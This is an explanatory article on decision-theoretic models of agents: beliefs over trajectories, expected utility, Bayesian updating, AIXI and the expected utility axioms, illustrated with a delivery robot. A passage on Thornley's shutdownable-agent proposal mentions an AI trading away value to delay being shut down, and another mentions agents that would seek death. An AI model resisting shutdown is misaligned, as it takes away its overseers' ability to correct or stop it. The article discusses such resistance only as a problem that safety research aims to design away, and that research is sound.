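# Modelling agents by their beliefs about future trajectories and their preferences over lotteries

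## The elements of the model and a worked example

In decision theory, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but also a machine. One common model describes an agent by its beliefs and its preferences. The beliefs are probabilities for each way the future might unfold if the agent acts in a certain way. The preferences compare probability distributions over futures, as well as single futures, because an agent in an uncertain world can rarely choose a future outright. Together, the beliefs and preferences rank the actions open to the agent. Philosophers, economists and statisticians developed the model with human choice in mind, and researchers in artificial intelligence later adopted it to design and describe artificial agents.

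### Basic terms

An *action* is what the agent does at one step, and an *observation* is what it then receives from the world, such as a camera image or a reply. The agent's *history* at a given time is the alternating sequence of actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does after each history. For example, "Turn back if the surface ahead glitters, otherwise drive on" is part of a policy. A whole policy covers every history that could arise, including those that never do, and some policies leave part of the choice to chance.

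A full policy settles everything the agent will ever do, but beliefs and preferences can help explain why the agent follows it. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, a paper on decisions under limited resources, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) compare two ways to describe an agent: listing its action for every contingency, or naming a quantity that its policy maximises. Both can pick out the same policy. They argue that the second has more explanatory power because it also contains a preference relation, and so a reason why the agent follows this policy and not another. They also warn that, for any policy, someone can construct a quantity that the policy maximises. Calling an agent optimal therefore means little without saying what it is optimal for.

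A *trajectory* is one complete way the agent's interaction with the world could go, written as a sequence of actions and observations. A *history* is the part of a trajectory that has already happened. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, a paper on building artificial agents that let people switch them off, Thornley (2025) uses conditions of the environment in place of observations and informally describes trajectories as the possible "lives" of an agent.

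A *lottery* is a probability distribution over trajectories, such as 0.6 for one and 0.4 for another. A trajectory that is certain to occur is a lottery with probability 1 on that trajectory. Most actions don't come with stated odds, so the agent's *subjective belief* is what turns an action into a lottery. This belief is the probability the agent gives to each trajectory, given what it does. The *true environment* consists of the probabilities with which observations actually follow the agent's actions. The definitions don't require the two to agree, so the agent's beliefs may be badly wrong.

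A *preference relation* is the agent's ranking of lotteries. Its basic form is weak preference, in which the agent ranks lottery B at least as high as lottery A. If the agent also ranks A at least as high as B, it is indifferent between them; otherwise, it strictly prefers B. The relation may also leave some pairs unranked, which can look just like indifference from the outside. But an indifferent agent will prefer either option once that option is improved, however slightly. A *preferential gap* is a lack of preference that survives at least some small improvement or worsening of one option. In Thornley's example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to mint without.

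There is some dispute about what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, and they take this judgement to explain what people choose. Thornley uses a behavioural definition: an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them at random. The formal model works with either definition. The behavioural one suits machines, to which the idea of judgement may not apply, but it doesn't allow for an agent that prefers one option and chooses another by mistake.

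A *utility function* gives each trajectory a number, chosen so that averages of these numbers reproduce the preference relation over lotteries. The average in question is *expected utility*: multiply the utility of each possible trajectory by its probability and add up the results. For an action *a*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*τ* | *a*) × U(*τ*)

where the sum runs over all trajectories *τ*, P(*τ* | *a*) is the agent's subjective belief that *τ* will happen if it does *a*, and U(*τ*) is the utility of *τ*. The same formula applies to a whole policy in place of a single action. Not every preference relation has a utility function that fits it; the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern gives the conditions under which one exists.

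Two further terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. A *reward* is a number assigned to a single step of interaction. The designer sets the *reward function*, the rule that assigns these numbers, as part of the problem. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often with later rewards counting for less. The agent's utility need not equal either the reward or the return.

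### The bridge and the road

A delivery robot has to bring a parcel to a customer on a winter day and can go by a bridge or by a road. The bridge is quicker but may have ice on it. There are three trajectories:

- bridge, arrives in one hour: utility 1
- bridge, slips on ice, parcel lost: utility 0
- road, arrives in three hours: utility 0.7

Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.8 that the bridge is safe. Crossing is then a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the first trajectory and a 0.2 chance of the second, and its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The road leads to the third trajectory for certain, so its expected utility is 0.7, and the robot crosses the bridge. Tossing a fair coin to choose the route has an expected utility of 0.75, which is lower than that of crossing.

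If the bridge and the robot's utilities stay the same but its belief that the bridge is safe falls to 0.6, crossing has an expected utility of 0.6 and the road still has 0.7, so the robot takes the road. The new belief need not be more accurate than the old one. Even if the bridge is in fact safe on 95 out of 100 such days, a robot with a belief of 0.6 takes the longer route. Saying that the robot "believes" something here means only that this probability enters the calculation.

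The robot can choose between the road for certain and a lottery between the best trajectory and the worst. If the lottery gives a 0.95 chance of the best, the robot takes the lottery; if it gives only 0.3, the robot takes the road. A utility of 0.7 for the road means that the robot is indifferent when the chance is 0.7. The values 0 and 1 for the worst and best trajectories are a choice of scale, like 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water, but once they are set, the robot's preferences determine the value for the road. Frank Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, suggested this way of finding utilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with three holiday destinations.

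The model needs preferences between lotteries because a simple ranking of the three trajectories, though easier to obtain, does not determine which route the robot takes. One hour is better than three hours, and three hours is better than a lost parcel. The numbers 1, 0.7 and 0 fit that order, but so do 1, 0.9 and 0. With a belief of 0.8 in the bridge, the robot takes the bridge under the first set (0.8 against 0.7) and the road under the second (0.8 against 0.9). The choice depends on how much risk of losing the parcel the robot would accept to save two hours, and only a preference between lotteries contains that information.

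### Two meanings of "state"

The word "state" causes a good deal of confusion because the fields that share this model use it for different things. In reinforcement learning, a state is a condition of the environment at one time, such as a robot being halfway across a bridge with its battery at 60 per cent. Decision theorists mean a *state of nature*, which is a way the whole world might be for all the agent knows. A trajectory passes through many states of the environment, but exactly one state of nature is actual, and the agent does not know which.

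Decision problems in the second tradition usually take the form of a table, and the philosopher Johanna Thoma traces this convention to Leonard Savage's theory of 1954. The rows are actions, the columns are states of nature, and the cells hold the outcomes. (Savage himself wrote "consequences" and not "outcomes", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*.) For the robot, the outcomes are trajectories:

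| | Bridge safe | Bridge icy |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | arrives in one hour (1) | slips on ice, parcel lost (0) |
| Take the road | arrives in three hours (0.7) | arrives in three hours (0.7) |

The belief of 0.8 is now the probability of the left-hand column. Each row gives the lottery for one action, in which each trajectory has the probability of its column. The bottom row has the same entry twice because ice on the bridge makes no difference on the road.

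The table works only if the agent cannot influence which column occurs. Thornley recounts a counterexample from the decision theorist James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. If the columns are "windshield smashed" and "windshield intact", keeping the $10 looks better in both, so not paying seems to be the right choice. But paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely, so the probability of each column depends on the action. The expected utility formula above avoids this mistake because its probabilities are conditional on the action. The agent has one belief about the windshield if it pays and another if it does not.

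### Origins

The attempt to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences goes back to Ramsey, who proposed a set of axioms in 1926 but did not give a full proof. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the narrower problem of deriving utilities from preferences over lotteries with known probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage began with preferences between actions whose results depend on the state of nature, and derived both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from them. His version became the standard one, perhaps because Ramsey had left out so much of the detail. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted it. Ortega and colleagues call it the field's de facto theory of rationality and note that researchers conceive virtually every algorithm for sequential decisions as maximising expected utility. Ramsey and Savage laid down simple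 conditions on preferences and worked out what followed from them. Thornley proposes a more practical project, "constructive decision theory", which involves training artificial agents until they satisfy such conditions.

### Why whole trajectories

The example assigns utilities to whole trajectories, not just to where they end. Two of the three trajectories end with the parcel in the customer's hands, but one has utility 1 and the other 0.7, because the customer waits two hours longer in the second. A utility function that depended only on the parcel's final location would have to give both the same utility.

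The two endings would differ if the end state included the time on the clock. More generally, an end state can include any fact about the journey, provided it contains a good enough record of what happened. But an end state with a complete record of the past amounts to a trajectory. It is simpler to start from trajectories and treat an agent that cares only about how things end as a special case, in which any two trajectories with the same ending have the same utility.

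Thornley imagines an artificial agent that runs for an indefinite time and cares only about making paperclips. In the trajectory ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩, it makes five paperclips at the first step and four at the second before people shut it down. The trajectory ⟨0, 0, shutdown⟩ has the same last entry, so the two are equal if judged by that entry alone, although the agent makes nine paperclips in the first and none in the second. Thornley's proposal also depends on length, which is a property of the whole trajectory and not of any single moment. It aims for an agent with no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so that the agent will not give anything up to delay being shut down.

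A model this general is hard to compute with. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, twenty steps already allow about 1.1 trillion trajectories. No agent could consider them one by one, and Ortega and colleagues point out that calculating the policy with the highest expected utility is intractable except in very restricted classes of problem. Savage had a more basic reservation. *Making decisions in large worlds* reports that he firmly held his kind of theory to be valid only in a "small world", where an agent can always consider what might happen before it acts. In a large world, some decisions have to wait until the situation arises. The delivery robot's world is small because the example leaves out traffic, flat batteries and customers who have gone out. Each of these would add trajectories, and the robot would need a probability and a utility for every one.

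## Beliefs: probabilities over possible futures

A long task has too many trajectories for the delivery robot to list a probability for each. The usual method is to build the probability of a whole trajectory from a probability for each action and each observation in it.

### One step at a time

Write a trajectory *τ* as *a*₁*o*₁*a*₂*o*₂…, where *a*ₜ is the action at step *t* and *o*ₜ is the observation that follows it. Let *h*ₜ be the history just before step *t*. The agent's belief in *τ*, given that it follows policy *π*, is then a product over all the steps:

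P(*τ* | *π*) = Πₜ *π*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) × *ν*(*o*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The factor *π*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action *a*ₜ after history *h*ₜ, and *ν*(*o*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the probability the agent gives to observation *o*ₜ after that history and action. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) write the policy and the environment as two separate products of such factors in *Agents and Devices*, a paper on telling agents apart from simple mechanisms.

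Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose its route and believes with probability 0.8 that the bridge is safe. The trajectory in which it crosses safely has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the one in which it slips has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The road trajectory has the remaining 0.5. If the robot always takes the bridge instead, the three probabilities become 0.8, 0.2 and 0, although its belief about the ice has not changed.

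A probability can always be split into steps, but the formula also assumes that the *ν* factors stay the same whichever policy the agent follows. This assumption lets the agent compare policies by putting each one into the formula while keeping its beliefs about the world fixed. But an agent may also have beliefs about what it will actually do later, and these can differ from its plan. A robot that plans to turn back at the first sign of ice, but expects that it will keep going, should not predict its future from the plan alone.

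*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent "decoupled" if it has beliefs only about its environment, and "embedded" if it predicts its own actions along with its observations. An embedded agent's own choice can be evidence about the rest of the world. The paper's example is a game between two identical copies of an AI agent. Each copy gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A decoupled agent treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own and defects. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it can justify cooperating. Most of the theory assumes decoupled agents, which is reasonable for a robot and a bridge, since the robot's choice of the bridge isn't evidence about the ice.

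### Not knowing which world it is

The robot's 0.8 comes from considering two possible environments, one with a safe bridge and one with an icy bridge, which it weights 0.8 and 0.2. The probability it gives any observation is the weighted average of that observation's probabilities in the two environments. This average is called a *mixture*. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) gives a short proof that a mixture of environment models is itself an environment model, so the agent can use the mixture in place of *ν* in the formula above.

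The agent then learns by changing the weights. The standard rule is *conditionalisation*, which sets the new probability of a hypothesis to its old probability conditional on the evidence. In a mixture, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of the new observation under that environment, then divides by the observation's probability under the whole mixture.

Suppose the robot has an ice sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not there is ice. Before it looks at the sensor, there are four possibilities:

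| | Warning | All-clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.2 |
| No ice | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1 |

If the sensor gives a warning, only the left-hand column is still possible, and ice accounts for 0.18 of its 0.26. The probability of ice rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. After an all-clear, it falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03. A warning from a sensor that is right nine times in ten leaves the robot well short of 90 per cent sure, because ice was unlikely to begin with and many warnings are false alarms. (What the sensor is worth to the robot depends on its utilities too.)

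We can put these numbers into the product. If the robot's policy is to always read the sensor and to cross the bridge after one warning in ten, the trajectory in which it reads the sensor, gets a warning, crosses and slips has probability 1 × 0.26 × 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.018. The 1 and the 0.1 come from the policy, and the 0.26 and the 0.69 come from the robot's beliefs about the world.

### AIXI and the choice of weights

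Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent introduced in 2000, extends this idea to a mixture of every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those with random events. AIXI conditionalises on its whole history and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward under the resulting mixture.

The initial weights favour simpler environments. By convention, an environment gets the weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Some bias of this kind is unavoidable if there are infinitely many hypotheses and the weights have to add up to one, because equal weights would add up to infinity if they were positive and to zero if they were zero. De Finetti and Savage thought an even spread over infinitely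 many possibilities should be allowed, so they rejected the requirement that infinite sums of probabilities work like finite ones.

AIXI is a standard to compare agents with, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) stresses that neither AIXI nor the measure of intelligence based on it is computable. Practical approximations use a smaller class of environments. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes one that mixes models that predict the next observation from a limited number of recent ones, giving more weight to the simpler models.

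The main theoretical support for mixtures is a convergence theorem, which Meulemans and colleagues trace to Blackwell and Dubins in 1962. If the true environment has a positive weight in the mixture, the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities almost surely. This holds even if the environment changes over time and never repeats itself. The total prediction error also has a limit, proportional to the logarithm of one over the true environment's initial weight. Under AIXI's weights, the agent therefore makes few mistakes when the true environment has a short description.

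But the theorem covers only the observations that the agent's own policy produces. A robot that always takes the road can learn to predict the road very well and still be wrong about the bridge. *AIXIjs* reports a result by Leike and Hutter that, for any computable policy, some choice of initial weights makes that policy's action always the uniquely best one, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. These weights are positive for every environment in the class. They can, for instance, heavily favour environments in which any departure from the policy leads to disaster, so the agent never departs from it and never learns whether the disaster would happen.

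It can also be hard to ensure that the mixture contains the true environment, particularly if the environment contains other agents. When two robots meet on a narrow bridge, each has to predict whether the other will give way. The first robot needs a hypothesis that matches the second robot's policy, but the second robot's best policy depends on its own hypotheses about the first. If the first robot lacks the right hypothesis, adding it changes that robot's predictions and perhaps its policy, which may then be missing from the second robot's hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues explain that a solution needs a class of hypotheses already rich enough to contain the best policies of agents that use it. They construct such a class for embedded agents, as earlier work had done for decoupled agents.

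### Must beliefs be probabilities?

So far the robot's degrees of belief have followed the rules of probability: none is negative, certainties have probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose instead that its degree of belief that the bridge is icy is 0.3, and its degree of belief that the bridge is not icy is 0.8. The rules require these to add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. Two arguments aim to show that a rational agent would not have such beliefs.

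The older argument goes back to Ramsey and concerns a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. It assumes that an agent with a degree of belief of 0.3 in ice should be willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there is ice. This isn't true of everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might gladly spend two dollars on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because he could then have to walk home. The argument requires the agent to accept the bets together. Stating the payoffs in utilities instead of dollars avoids this problem, but only by assuming that the utilities of separate bets add up.

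The next step is an undisputed theorem. If an agent's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Here, the robot pays 30 cents for a ticket on ice and 80 cents for a ticket on no ice. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so the robot loses 10 cents whatever the weather. Kemeny and Lehman separately proved a converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument needs this as well, because obeying the rules would be little use if the agent could still face a guaranteed loss.

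The last premise, that being open to a sure loss makes an agent irrational, is the weakest part of the argument. The robot may never meet a bookmaker who could exploit it, and it could refuse to bet if it did. The philosopher Alan Hájek also points out that the same prices allow a sure gain, because the robot makes 10 cents if it sells the two tickets instead of buying them. He suggests repairing the argument by having agents accept any bet that is fair or better than fair. Agents with proper probabilities can then collect sure gains too.

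Ramsey may have been concerned with inconsistency rather than lost money. He wrote that if someone broke the rules, their choices would depend on how the options were presented, which he called absurd. The robot would pay $1.10 for two tickets that together are worth exactly $1, so it values bets inconsistently even if nobody ever offers it one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this version of the argument as defensible. But the inconsistency comes from the robot's beliefs combined with how it values bets, and it is less clear that a rational agent has to connect the two in this way.

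The other argument leaves out betting. James Joyce put forward the original version in 1998, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* recounts. Its starting premise is that beliefs are better the more accurate they are, and that there is a suitable way to measure this. One popular measure, the Brier score, takes the difference between each degree of belief and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), squares it, and adds up the results. In the form used here, a lower score is better. The robot's beliefs can then be compared with a pair that adds up to one:

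| | Score if icy | Score if not icy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in ice, 0.8 in no ice | 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13 | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 |
| 0.25 in ice, 0.75 in no ice | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |

The second pair is more accurate either way. A theorem generalises the example to any finite set of propositions and any continuous measure of accuracy, provided that an agent whose beliefs obey the rules of probability always expects its own numbers to score better than any others. Under such a measure, for any beliefs that break these rules, there is an alternative that obeys them and is more accurate in every possible state of the world. No such alternative exists for beliefs that already obey the rules.

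Many measures meet these conditions, which raises an objection to the premise about accuracy. Different measures may favour different replacements for the robot's beliefs, and a replacement that is better by one measure may risk a very bad score by another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) credits this point to Aaron Bronfman. If no single replacement is better under every acceptable measure, the robot might reasonably keep its current beliefs.

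The argument also needs the rule that you shouldn't hold a set of beliefs if some rival set is more accurate in every state and has no such rival itself. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson question this rule with the example of a trick coin. You know its chance of heads is 0.7, so you believe in heads to degree 0.7, but you believe in tails to degree 0.6. Under the Brier score, every rival set that is more accurate in both states has a number other than 0.7 for heads, yet 0.7 is the only one of your two numbers your evidence supports. It's not obvious that you should give it up for a guaranteed gain in accuracy.

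The rule also fails if your beliefs can influence the facts. In another example, a mind-reader controls whether some statement is true. He makes it true if you believe it to degree 0.8 and its negation to degree 0.1, and otherwise arranges things so that your beliefs are rather inaccurate. You do best to hold those degrees of belief, even though they add up to only 0.9. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew accept this conclusion and limit the argument to cases where believing something doesn't affect whether it is true. The argument still applies to the robot, because its beliefs about the bridge don't affect the ice.

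### Must agents conditionalise?

Both arguments have versions that apply to changes of belief. Suppose the robot starts with the beliefs in the sensor table but plans to move to 0.5, instead of 0.69, if it gets a warning. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells it three tickets before it reads the sensor:

| Ticket pays if there is | Price | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| a warning and ice | $18.00 | $100.00 |
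| an all-clear | $51.23 | $69.23 |
| a warning | $5.00 | $19.23 |

Each price is fair by the robot's own beliefs, and the total is $74.23. After an all-clear, the robot collects $69.23. After a warning, it collects $19.23 and sells the first ticket back for $50, since it now thinks ice has a 50% chance. That also adds up to $69.23, so the robot loses $5 either way. David Lewis devised the general recipe, but Bas van Fraassen noticed that it works only if the bookmaker can rely on the robot's plan. The argument is therefore an objection to planning to update in some other way, but not to updating that way without a plan.

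Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that conditionalising is the plan with the highest expected accuracy for an agent who knows which pieces of evidence might arrive and will learn exactly one of them. Their argument assumes that the agent should maximise expected accuracy. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow replaced that assumption with a theory of choice that gives extra consideration to risk, and got a different updating rule.

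### The danger of zero

Both versions apply only to evidence that had a positive probability beforehand. Conditionalising means dividing by the probability of the evidence, so the result is undefined if that probability was zero. For example, if a robot is certain that there is no ice and that its sensor never errs, neither version determines what it should believe when the sensor gives an ice warning.

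More often, the evidence has some probability but the right hypothesis has none. If the robot gives ice a probability of zero and allows for sensor errors, it treats every warning as a false alarm. Even a hundred warnings make no difference, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Suppose the robot instead starts with a probability of 0.001. If the sensor's errors are independent, each warning multiplies the odds of ice by nine, so the probability is about 0.42 after three warnings and about 0.87 after four. This is one reason Meulemans and colleagues assume that every environment in a mixture starts with a positive weight. However, any environment the designer leaves out of the mixture effectively has a weight of zero.

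Conditionalisation also permanently reduces the probability of an environment to zero if that environment rules out what the agent has just observed. *AIXIjs* compares this to Karl Popper's picture of science as conjecture and refutation. The reduction is right if the observation was correct, but if the robot mistook a reflection for the warning light, it has become certain of something false. Under Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, the agent works out its new belief for each possible reading and averages them, weighted by how likely each reading now seems. If the robot is 70 per cent sure that it saw a warning, its new probability of ice is 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.03, or about 0.49. Both readings remain possible, so the robot can later change its mind about which one it saw. However, a hypothesis that started at zero stays there under this rule too.

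### When the probabilities don't add up to one

Some programs print a few observations and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can pick out all such programs, so AIXI's mixture has to include them. The probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than one. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from rewards to utilities over whole histories, so they need to interpret the missing probability.

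Many researchers have read the missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends or that the agent dies. The agent then needs a utility for every history that stops early. With rewards, the usual choice is to count those received before the end and zero afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has an even chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If the reward at step *t* is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter found that agents whose rewards are all negative would seek death under this treatment, because zero is better than anything they could get by continuing.

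We can instead interpret the missing probability as ignorance. The world continues, but some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, and the agent doesn't know how to divide the missing probability among possible futures. Its belief is then a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing it. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate such a set with the *Choquet integral*, which builds up expected utility one level at a time.

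Suppose the robot finds a canal path that is sure to get the parcel there, in either one hour (utility 1) or three (utility 0.7). It gives the quick trip a probability of 0.5 and the slow trip 0.3, with 0.2 missing. Both trips provide a utility of at least 0.7, so the integral counts the first 0.7 in full. Only the quick trip provides the other 0.3, and its probability is 0.5, so it adds 0.15, for a total of 0.85. The robot would get the same answer by giving all the missing probability to the slow trip, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. In Wyeth and Hutter's setting, the Choquet integral of a bounded utility always equals the lowest expected utility in the set, so an agent that uses it assumes the worst about whatever it doesn't know.

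The canal path's value changes if the same 0.2 is treated differently. If 0.2 is the chance that the parcel is lost, an outcome with utility 0, the path is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.71. If the robot instead scales up the two known probabilities to sum to one, much as Ray Solomonoff proposed for sequence prediction, the path is worth about 0.89.

Death and ignorance lead to the same value if the utility is a sum of rewards that are never negative and can be zero. The worst possible future then has zero reward at every step, so it is worth the same as stopping. In the example with two actions, however, the smallest reward is 1, so even the worst future gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always choosing action 2 is now worth 4/3, and the agent prefers the action it avoided before.

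Wyeth and Hutter's case for treating missing probability as ignorance is partly technical. If the utility function is continuous and a program can approximate it from below, a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below, which isn't always possible when missing probability means death. They also know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. But they call their own analysis exploratory and "not very deep", and concede that ignorance by itself gives an agent no reason to be pessimistic. They suggest it might be better to look for a well-founded way of scaling the probabilities back up to one. The Choquet integral also can't entirely replace the death interpretation, because some utilities that an agent could assign to dying at various points don't correspond to any such integral.

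## Preferences over lotteries and the expected utility theorem

An agent's beliefs associate each action with a lottery, and which lottery it takes depends on its preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found four conditions, or *axioms*, under which a utility function can describe those preferences. Each axiom has critics who think a sensible agent could violate it.

### Choosing and judging

If a preference is a disposition to choose, a robot that always chooses the road rather than the bridge prefers the road by definition. If a preference is a mental state, such as a judgement, the robot's choices are only evidence that it prefers the road.

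If preferences are defined as judgements, the axioms are standards of consistency, and a person who finds that their judgements break one has a reason to reconsider. If they are defined as dispositions instead, the axioms describe behaviour, and a designer can ask whether training will produce an agent that fits the description and whether that would be good.

The definition also affects which lotteries an agent's preferences can cover. The theorem needs a ranking of every lottery over trajectories, including those no environment would ever offer. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) state explicitly in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that goals rank possible futures without reference to the environment, which only limits the futures that can occur. An agent can easily judge a lottery that nobody will offer, but a disposition can cover it only as a claim about what the agent would choose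 in a situation that never arises, and most such claims are impossible to check.

### The four axioms

A mixture of two lotteries is itself a lottery. Write *p*A + (1 − *p*)C for the lottery that leads to lottery A with probability *p* and to lottery C otherwise. The axioms apply to any lotteries A, B and C:

- *Completeness*: the agent ranks A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A, or both.
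- *Transitivity*: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- *Independence*: for any *p* between 0 and 1 (but not 0 or 1 itself), the agent ranks A at least as high as B if and only if it ranks *p*A + (1 − *p*)C at least as high as *p*B + (1 − *p*)C.
- *Continuity*: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, there is some *p* at which it is indifferent between B and *p*A + (1 − *p*)C.

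Completeness allows indifference but rules out preferential gaps. Continuity requires a break-even probability, such as the 0.7 at which the robot is indifferent between the road and a lottery over the best and worst trajectories.

For independence, suppose the customer tosses a coin. On heads, they collect the parcel from the depot, and on tails, the robot delivers it. If the robot prefers the road to the bridge, it should also prefer "road if tails" to "bridge if tails". The two lotteries have the same outcome on heads, so the possibility of heads shouldn't affect the choice.

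### Building the utility scale

The theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent ranks lottery A at least as high as lottery B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, its preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of real numbers is. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, shrinks the difference between their expected utilities but can't reverse it, so independence holds. Continuity holds because the expected utility of a mixture changes continuously with the mixing probability *p*.

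For the other direction, suppose that the preferences satisfy the axioms and that there are finitely many trajectories. Completeness and transitivity guarantee a best trajectory and a worst one, which for the robot are the one-hour delivery and the lost parcel. Give them utilities 1 and 0. (If the agent is indifferent between them, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant will do.)

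If two lotteries can yield only the best or the worst trajectory, the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of the best. For example, suppose the first lottery gives a 0.8 chance of the best and the second gives a 0.6 chance. Both contain a 0.6 chance of the best and a 0.2 chance of the worst. They differ only in the remaining 0.2, which goes to the best trajectory in the first lottery and to the worst in the second. The agent prefers the best trajectory to the worst, so by independence it prefers the first lottery.

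By continuity, there is then a probability *p* for each trajectory such that the agent is indifferent between that trajectory and a lottery that gives the best trajectory with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The trajectory's utility is this probability, which is unique because the agent strictly prefers lotteries with a higher chance of the best trajectory.

Suppose a lottery gives a 0.4 chance of the one-hour delivery and a 0.6 chance of the three-hour delivery. The robot is indifferent between the three-hour delivery and a 0.7 chance of the best trajectory, so by independence we can substitute one for the other. The new lottery contains only the best and worst trajectories, and its chance of the best is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. The same substitution works for any lottery, and the agent prefers higher chances of the best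 trajectory, so it ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

Bowling and colleagues allow infinitely many trajectories, so there may be no best or worst. The construction then starts from any two trajectories that the agent doesn't rank equally, and extends the scale beyond them. (Splitting the resulting utility into a reward for each step requires a further axiom.)

The theorem requires the agent's preferences to satisfy certain axioms, but it doesn't require the agent to calculate anything. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) argues that specifying objectives through such preferences lets designers state what they want separately from how the environment works, and reliably compare policies that fall short of the best one.

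### What the numbers mean

The preferences fix the utility function except for its zero point and its unit. If U represents the preferences, so does *a*U + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Multiplying the robot's utilities by 10 and subtracting 3 gives 7, 4 and −3. With a belief of 0.8 in the bridge, crossing now has an expected utility of 5 and the road has 4, so the robot still crosses.

Keeping the trajectories in order isn't enough, as the earlier change in the road's utility from 0.7 to 0.9 showed.

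Ratios of utility differences are therefore meaningful, but ratios of utilities are not. On either scale, the step from a lost parcel to a slow delivery is 7/3 as large as the step from a slow delivery to a fast one. But the utility of a slow delivery is 70 per cent of the utility of a fast one on one scale and 4/7 of it on the other. We also can't compare or add the utilities of two agents without deciding how to match their scales.

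### Allais and independence

As Bowling and colleagues recall, independence made people sceptical of the theorem early on. The best-known objection comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. In a common version, the agent chooses between A and B, then separately between C and D. The prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets comes up:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
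|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A is certain, and D over C because a 10 per cent chance of $5 million seems better than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If we set the utility of nothing to 0, the first choice requires 0.11 × U($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

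The table shows where the usual choices break independence. A and B have the same entry in the last column, and so do C and D. Without that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage made the usual choices at first, but changed his mind after setting out the options this way.

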